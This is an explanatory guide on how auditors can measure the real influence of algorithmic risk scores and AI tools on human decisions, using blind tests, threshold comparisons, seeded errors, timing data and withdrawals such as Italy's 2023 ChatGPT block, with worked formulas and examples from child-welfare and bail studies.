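Auditors who know that an office uses a tool still have to find out how many decisions would be different without it. They cannot work this out from a low override rate. Suppose caseworkers agree with a tool in 95 per cent of cases, the figure often given for VioGén. The tool's net influence is 25 percentage points if they would have reached the same answer in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation, but only one point if they would have done so in 94 per cent.

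net influence = agreement when staff see the recommendation − agreement when they do not

Office records usually contain only the first of these rates, so the auditor has to find decisions that staff made without the tool or arrange for staff to make some.

A net influence of one point can result from larger effects that mostly cancel out. In the second case, the tool might have led staff to switch to its answer in 6 per cent of decisions and away from it in another 5 per cent. It would then have changed 11 per cent of decisions, although agreement rose only from 94 to 95 per cent.

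### Hiding the score in a random sample

The most direct test is to have the software calculate a recommendation for every case but hide it from decision-makers in a random sample of cases. Because the sample is random, any large difference in how often decisions match the shown and hidden recommendations should come from seeing them.

Researchers ran this test in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature or demand cash bail. A risk tool recommended one or the other, but the judge saw its advice in only about half the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) published the counts behind these rates in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

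| The tool recommended | Judge agreed when advice was hidden | Judge agreed when advice was shown | Net influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 85.1% of 599 cases | 88.6% of 613 cases | 3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 43.3% of 344 cases | 51.6% of 335 cases | 8.3 points |
| Either | 69.9% of 943 cases | 75.5% of 948 cases | 5.6 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the tool's overall influence was about 2 to 10 points. An auditor who knew only that the judge agreed with the tool three-quarters of the time could easily have greatly overestimated that influence. The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the advice than without it.

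Agreement with a tool can be the wrong thing to measure when the tool gives a score but no recommendation. The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, in a Colorado county, covered 4,681 children and hid the risk score for a random set of households. Teams that saw the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. An auditor looking for closer agreement with the score would have found almost none. But children in the group with visible scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, but a combined measure of harm reached it. The teams' notes suggest that the score changed which facts they discussed.

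A tool can also affect decisions about a small group without changing the average much. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, they arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the rest. Auditors should therefore decide before the test which groups they will examine separately.

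A blind test can underestimate a tool's influence if staff don't look at it. The Colorado teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could have seen it. If the tool had no effect in the other cases, the auditor can divide the measured effect by 0.73 to estimate its effect when staff used it.

Comparing decisions made with and without a tool can also underestimate its influence if staff have learned to imitate it. A caseworker who has seen 5,000 scores may guess the next one and act on her guess, so her decisions agree with the tool even when it is hidden. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits in the first three quarters of their sample, which suggests that the teams learned little from the scores, but the estimates were imprecise. They also kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again, so that a family in the group without scores would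 not get one the next time.

Auditors can sometimes use cases where an accident hid the score, but these are less reliable than cases chosen at random. In a large county in the western United States, a technical limit meant that teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that showing the score had small effects that faded over time. But teams investigated 48 per cent of morning cases and 37 per cent of afternoon ones, and the two sessions received different kinds of reports. Records from before the tool's launch did not show which session had handled each case, so nobody could check whether the gap already existed.

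A cheaper version asks staff to record a provisional decision before the software reveals its recommendation. The auditor then counts how often they switch:

switch rate = initial disagreements that become agreements ÷ all initial disagreements

Auditors can ask people to write down an answer before seeing the tool's output, then check whether they change it afterwards. This needs fewer cases than comparing separate groups with and without the tool, because each decision serves as its own comparison. However, writing down an answer may make people more reluctant to change it, so the tool could have more influence in ordinary work than in the test.

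### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

An office that will not hide its scores may still be able to use its past records. Suppose a housing tool scores applications from 0 to 100 and labels those at 60 or above "urgent". Families who score 59 and 61 should be much alike, but only one of them gets the label. The auditor calculates

jump = share approved just above the threshold − share approved just below it

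If staff approve 75 per cent of 200 applications just above the line and 35 per cent of 200 just below it, the jump is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. Staff may approve more applications as scores rise, with or without a label, so a more careful auditor fits a trend on each side and measures the gap between the two trends at a score of 60.

The test assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report of child abuse whose score passes a certain level. A jump there would reflect both the score and the approval requirement. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, rejected the test for another reason. The facts used to calculate the county's scores take discrete values, so families just above and just below the threshold may differ in important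 ways.

Staff can also spoil the comparison by adjusting their answers to get the score they want. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports that some child welfare workers in one American state manipulated a risk assessment. Auditors can look for this by counting cases near the cutoff score. If the cutoff is 60, and 300 applications score 60 but only 90 score 59, someone has probably been raising scores to reach it.

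Even a clean result measures only the effect of the label, and only for cases near the threshold. If staff can see the exact score and ignore the label, they will treat scores of 59 and 61 alike. The jump at the threshold will then be close to zero, however much the scores influence them.

### Planting errors and counting how many staff catch

Auditors can also test reviewers directly by mixing deliberately wrong outputs, called seeded errors, with real ones. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with misleading information to check that human review is meaningful.

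Suppose an auditor plants 40 wrong recommendations and staff catch 8.

catch rate = errors caught ÷ errors planted = 8 ÷ 40 = 20 per cent

The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval, with c as the catch rate and n as the number of errors planted, is

c ± 1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

The standard margin-of-error formula gives a catch rate of 8 to 32 per cent, but it is unreliable for small samples. Wilson's method, which handles them better, gives about 10 to 35 per cent. The office can no longer claim that its reviewers catch most errors, but it doesn't know whether they catch one in ten or one in three. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin of error would shrink to about 6 percentage points either way.

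Auditors can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors staff miss. If staff caught 12 real errors last month and usually catch 20 per cent, the tool probably made about 60, of which about 48 went unnoticed. Given the interval around the catch rate, the tool could have made between about 35 and 115 errors.

These estimates are reliable only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A claimant's age entered as 240, for example, is too easy to spot. Errors found in past appeals are better test cases, although the hardest errors may never have been found. Auditors should also give the 40 errors to many reviewers, because eight catches by one reviewer are weak evidence of how many her colleagues would catch.

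Auditors must also check how often staff reject correct recommendations. Staff who reject 20 per cent of both the planted errors and the correct recommendations are not detecting errors.

A missed error does not prove that the tool misled the reviewer, who might have made the same mistake alone. To measure the tool's effect, the auditor can give the same 40 files to other staff without a recommendation. If these staff decide 28 files correctly (70 per cent), and those who saw the wrong advice decided 20 per cent correctly, the advice reduced accuracy by 50 percentage points.

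### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County created something close to a seeded-error test. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which reports to investigate. The score is the higher of two predicted risks, that someone will report the child again and that the county will remove the child from home. If a call concerns several children, staff see the highest child's score. When the removal score reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but staff could still dismiss it with a supervisor's approval.

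Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated certain scores from incomplete family histories. Most of the scores staff saw were still correct or nearly correct. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been. They studied 11,802 referrals in which the tool had shown a score and staff had a choice.

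The tool clearly influenced which cases staff investigated. They investigated about 45 per cent of all cases both before and after its launch, but among cases that deserved the mandatory mark, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Staff were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases it marked as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others.

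Those decisions also seem to have been good. When staff investigated a case in that range whose score was too low, the county provided services more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent for the others. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report from the county's human services department, investigators never see the score, so their findings are a fairly independent check on the hotline's decisions.

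The study shows that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but not that they noticed the errors, because the fault did not affect cases at random. In their later analysis of the same episode, Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other information which scores would be wrong. The cases with scores that were too low may have sounded more alarming on the telephone, and staff could have investigated them for that reason without suspecting the score.

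The evidence on mistaken marks is much weaker. The later analysis included only 41 such cases, so a rate of 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points. It also found signs that staff investigated these cases more often than similar unmarked ones, and that the investigations led to services less often. Staff may therefore have resisted mistaken marks more than correct ones but still followed them too often.

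The study also does not measure net influence, because nobody hid the scores at random. Its result may depend on working conditions that other offices lack. Hotline staff heard or read the allegation and could open the family's full records, which still contained the history that the tool had lost. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. A caseworker who sees only a computer's summary and has ten minutes to approve it is much less likely to notice that something is missing.

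### Timing decisions

Decision times are cheap to collect because most case software already records when someone opens and closes a file. An auditor can calculate two quantities from them:

rushed share = decisions faster than the shortest plausible reading time ÷ all decisions

time saved = average time without the tool − average time with it

If reading a disability claim takes at least six minutes, and caseworkers approve 70 per cent of the tool's recommendations within one minute, they are not reading those claims. The time the tool saves is the extra staff time the office would need without it. If a decision takes 12 minutes with the tool and 20 without it, a team that handles 30 claims a day would need four more hours to do the same work.

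The rushed share can prove that some cases were decided too quickly for anyone to have read the file, but it cannot prove that someone read the files in the slower cases. A caseworker may have left a file open while she had lunch, and staff who learn that auditors are timing them can do the same on purpose. Auditors also have to base the shortest plausible time on watching experienced staff do the work properly, since they may handle a simple claim much faster than a manager expects.

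Time saved is a misleading measure if staff use the tool on easy cases but not on hard ones. Combining timing with a blind test avoids this, because the cases with a score are then chosen at random. Fixed schedules can also hide a saving. In the county with morning and afternoon meetings, each team had an hour for up to four referrals and might have used the full hour whether or not it had scores.

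A tool can influence decisions without saving any time. In the Colorado trial, teams with the score talked for about as long as teams without it, but apparently chose better cases. An auditor who measured only discussion time would have concluded that the tool hardly mattered.

### Withdrawing the tool, and Italy's block on ChatGPT

Blind tests measure influence on single decisions. To find out what the institution as a whole would lose, an auditor has to take the tool away from a whole team and compare it with a similar team that keeps it:

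effect of withdrawal = change in the team that lost the tool − change in the team that kept it

If the first team's output falls from 200 letters a day to 150 and the second's falls from 200 to 190, the withdrawal reduced the first team's output by 40 letters a day. The other ten were presumably lost to something that affected both teams, such as a holiday. This assumes that both teams' output would have changed by the same amount without the withdrawal.

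Italy provided a national version of this test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France. The researchers had made this comparison within three weeks of the block's start.

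Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50 per cent over the first two working days. There was no significant difference in the next three working days examined. But users released new versions on only about 2.4 per cent of days, and the margin of error for the estimated fall runs from roughly 10 per cent to roughly 90 per cent. Broader measures of output did not change significantly even in the first two days.

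Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured output in several ways. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output. However, Italian users resolved fewer reported problems, one of the more routine tasks. Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, but this gain then shrank. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with wrong answers or distracting them.

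Readers who still cite the 50 per cent fall are therefore relying on a result its authors have superseded. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of software developers, estimated that the block immediately reduced productivity by 8.7 per cent. The estimates differ in size and even in direction, so the block is poor evidence that programmers depended heavily on ChatGPT in 2023. It is even weaker evidence about programmers now, who delegate far more of their work to AI.

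Nobody knows how many people evaded the block, or how many did so for work, but many looked for a way round it. On its first working day, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, and they averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which let people reach websites through hidden relays, rose by about 9 per cent.

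Evasion makes a withdrawal look less costly than it is. If a share e of users keep the tool and lose nothing, then

true effect = measured effect ÷ (1 − e)

If a third of the affected developers had evaded the block, a measured loss of 8.7 per cent would imply a true loss of about 13 per cent for the rest. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, still worked in Italy, so the test measured the effect of losing one product without notice rather than losing AI altogether.

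A more recent diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), followed knowledge workers who lost access to language models. Diaries can record effects that output counts miss, such as a worker postponing a difficult report until the tool returns, but measuring how much output an office lost also requires data from a comparable group.

Short failures inside an institution can be more informative than a national block. During the Colorado trial, the score was temporarily unavailable for 11 per cent of the children whose cases should have had one. Their outcomes resembled those of children in the group without scores, which supports the view that seeing the score made the difference. To get this evidence, the researchers only had to keep a record of the failures.

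How long a tool is withdrawn determines what auditors measure. A one-day withdrawal mostly measures disruption, since staff can put off hard cases until the next day. Over several weeks, the loss may shrink as staff find substitutes, or a backlog may reveal a loss that was invisible at first. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research falls in between.

### Harm, watched staff and lost skills

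A seeded error in a child abuse case could leave a child with a violent parent. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that running their study as a randomised trial would be unethical, which is why the accident in Allegheny County was so valuable. Auditors can avoid this danger by planting errors only in copies of closed cases, where no decision will take effect. If reviewers would recognise closed cases, auditors can use live ones, with someone outside the team holding the correct result and intercepting each planted error before anyone acts on it. That safeguard can fail, so an office should not use it where missing one error could injure someone.

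Hiding a good score can also do harm. If the Colorado estimate is right, showing the score prevented about 34 injury admissions for every 1,000 children, a benefit the other group did not get. The trial was defensible because nobody knew beforehand whether the score would help, but hiding the same score there today would be harder to justify. An auditor could instead hide it only until the team records a provisional decision, then reveal it before anyone acts on that decision.

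People may also work differently when they know they are being tested. The Colorado staff knew about the trial and could see when a score was missing. A caseworker who notices this might read the file with unusual care and so seem less dependent on the tool than she normally is. Auditors can check for this by comparing ordinary cases before and during the test. If staff override 5 per cent of visible recommendations before the test and 12 per cent during it, the test has changed their behaviour. Telling staff that there will be tests over the coming year, without identifying the cases, is fairer than complete secrecy and gives them less reason to work differently for a week.

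Comparing decisions made with and without a tool overstates how much the tool has improved them if staff have lost skills since adopting it. Suppose caseworkers decided 80 per cent of claims correctly before their office bought a tool, and now decide 85 per cent correctly with it and 65 per cent without it. A blind test would show a difference of 20 percentage points, which fairly measures how much the office depends on the tool today. But accuracy has risen only 5 points since the office bought it, because the other 15 points make up for skill the staff have lost.

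Few offices have good records of how accurate their staff were before the tool arrived, so an auditor can compare people who learned the job before then with people hired later, preferably with similar years of experience. If only the first group catches planted errors, the office will lose that safeguard as they retire. Regular practice without the tool could preserve some of that skill, and each session would also provide data for a blind test.

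### A sequence that one agency could follow

The welfare office whose caseworkers agree with a disability benefit tool in 95 per cent of cases could run most of these tests within six months. Suppose it handles 1,000 claims a month and the tool recommends refusing 200 of them. The auditor should first look for undeclared tools, because hiding the official recommendation proves little if caseworkers can get another from a chatbot. The auditor should then run the tests in order, from the safest to the most disruptive.

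1. In the first month, the auditor studies existing records. She separates recommended refusals from recommended grants, compares caseworkers, and measures how quickly they decide. ICO guidance expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, so a British office should already have much of this. If the tool has a threshold, she also compares cases on either side of it and looks for suspicious clusters.

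2. In the second month, caseworkers review 160 copies of closed claims with planted errors, mixed with at least as many correct ones. At 20 minutes a file, 320 files take about 107 hours of staff time, which the office has to budget for. Otherwise caseworkers will rush the test, their real claims or both.

3. From the third month to the fifth, the software hides the recommendation in a random half of the 600 files where the tool recommends refusal, and in a tenth of the rest. If caseworkers agree with 95 per cent of the refusals they can see and would reach 70 per cent of them alone, the margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 6 points. A second caseworker checks every refusal in the test before the letter goes out.

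4. In the sixth month, one team works without the tool for two weeks while a similar team keeps it. The auditor compares output, waiting times and the quality of a sample of decisions, and asks staff privately whether they used anything else. The office restores the tool early if urgent claims start to wait longer than an agreed limit.

Before the third step, the auditor and the office should agree in writing what the office will do in response to each result. They might decide that if the tool's net influence on refusals is more than 10 points, the office must treat it as helping to decide claims and give applicants the explanations and appeals that this status requires. Without this agreement, managers who dislike the result can argue afterwards that an influence of 25 points is small.

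The office should skip the two-week withdrawal if the earlier tests show that caseworkers can no longer decide claims safely without the tool. The withdrawal would harm claimants only to confirm a dependence the office already knew about. The money would be better spent on retraining staff and then testing them blind again. The office should also repeat the blind test whenever it changes the model or cuts staff, because caseworkers who had 20 minutes for each claim during the audit may have only ten the following year.
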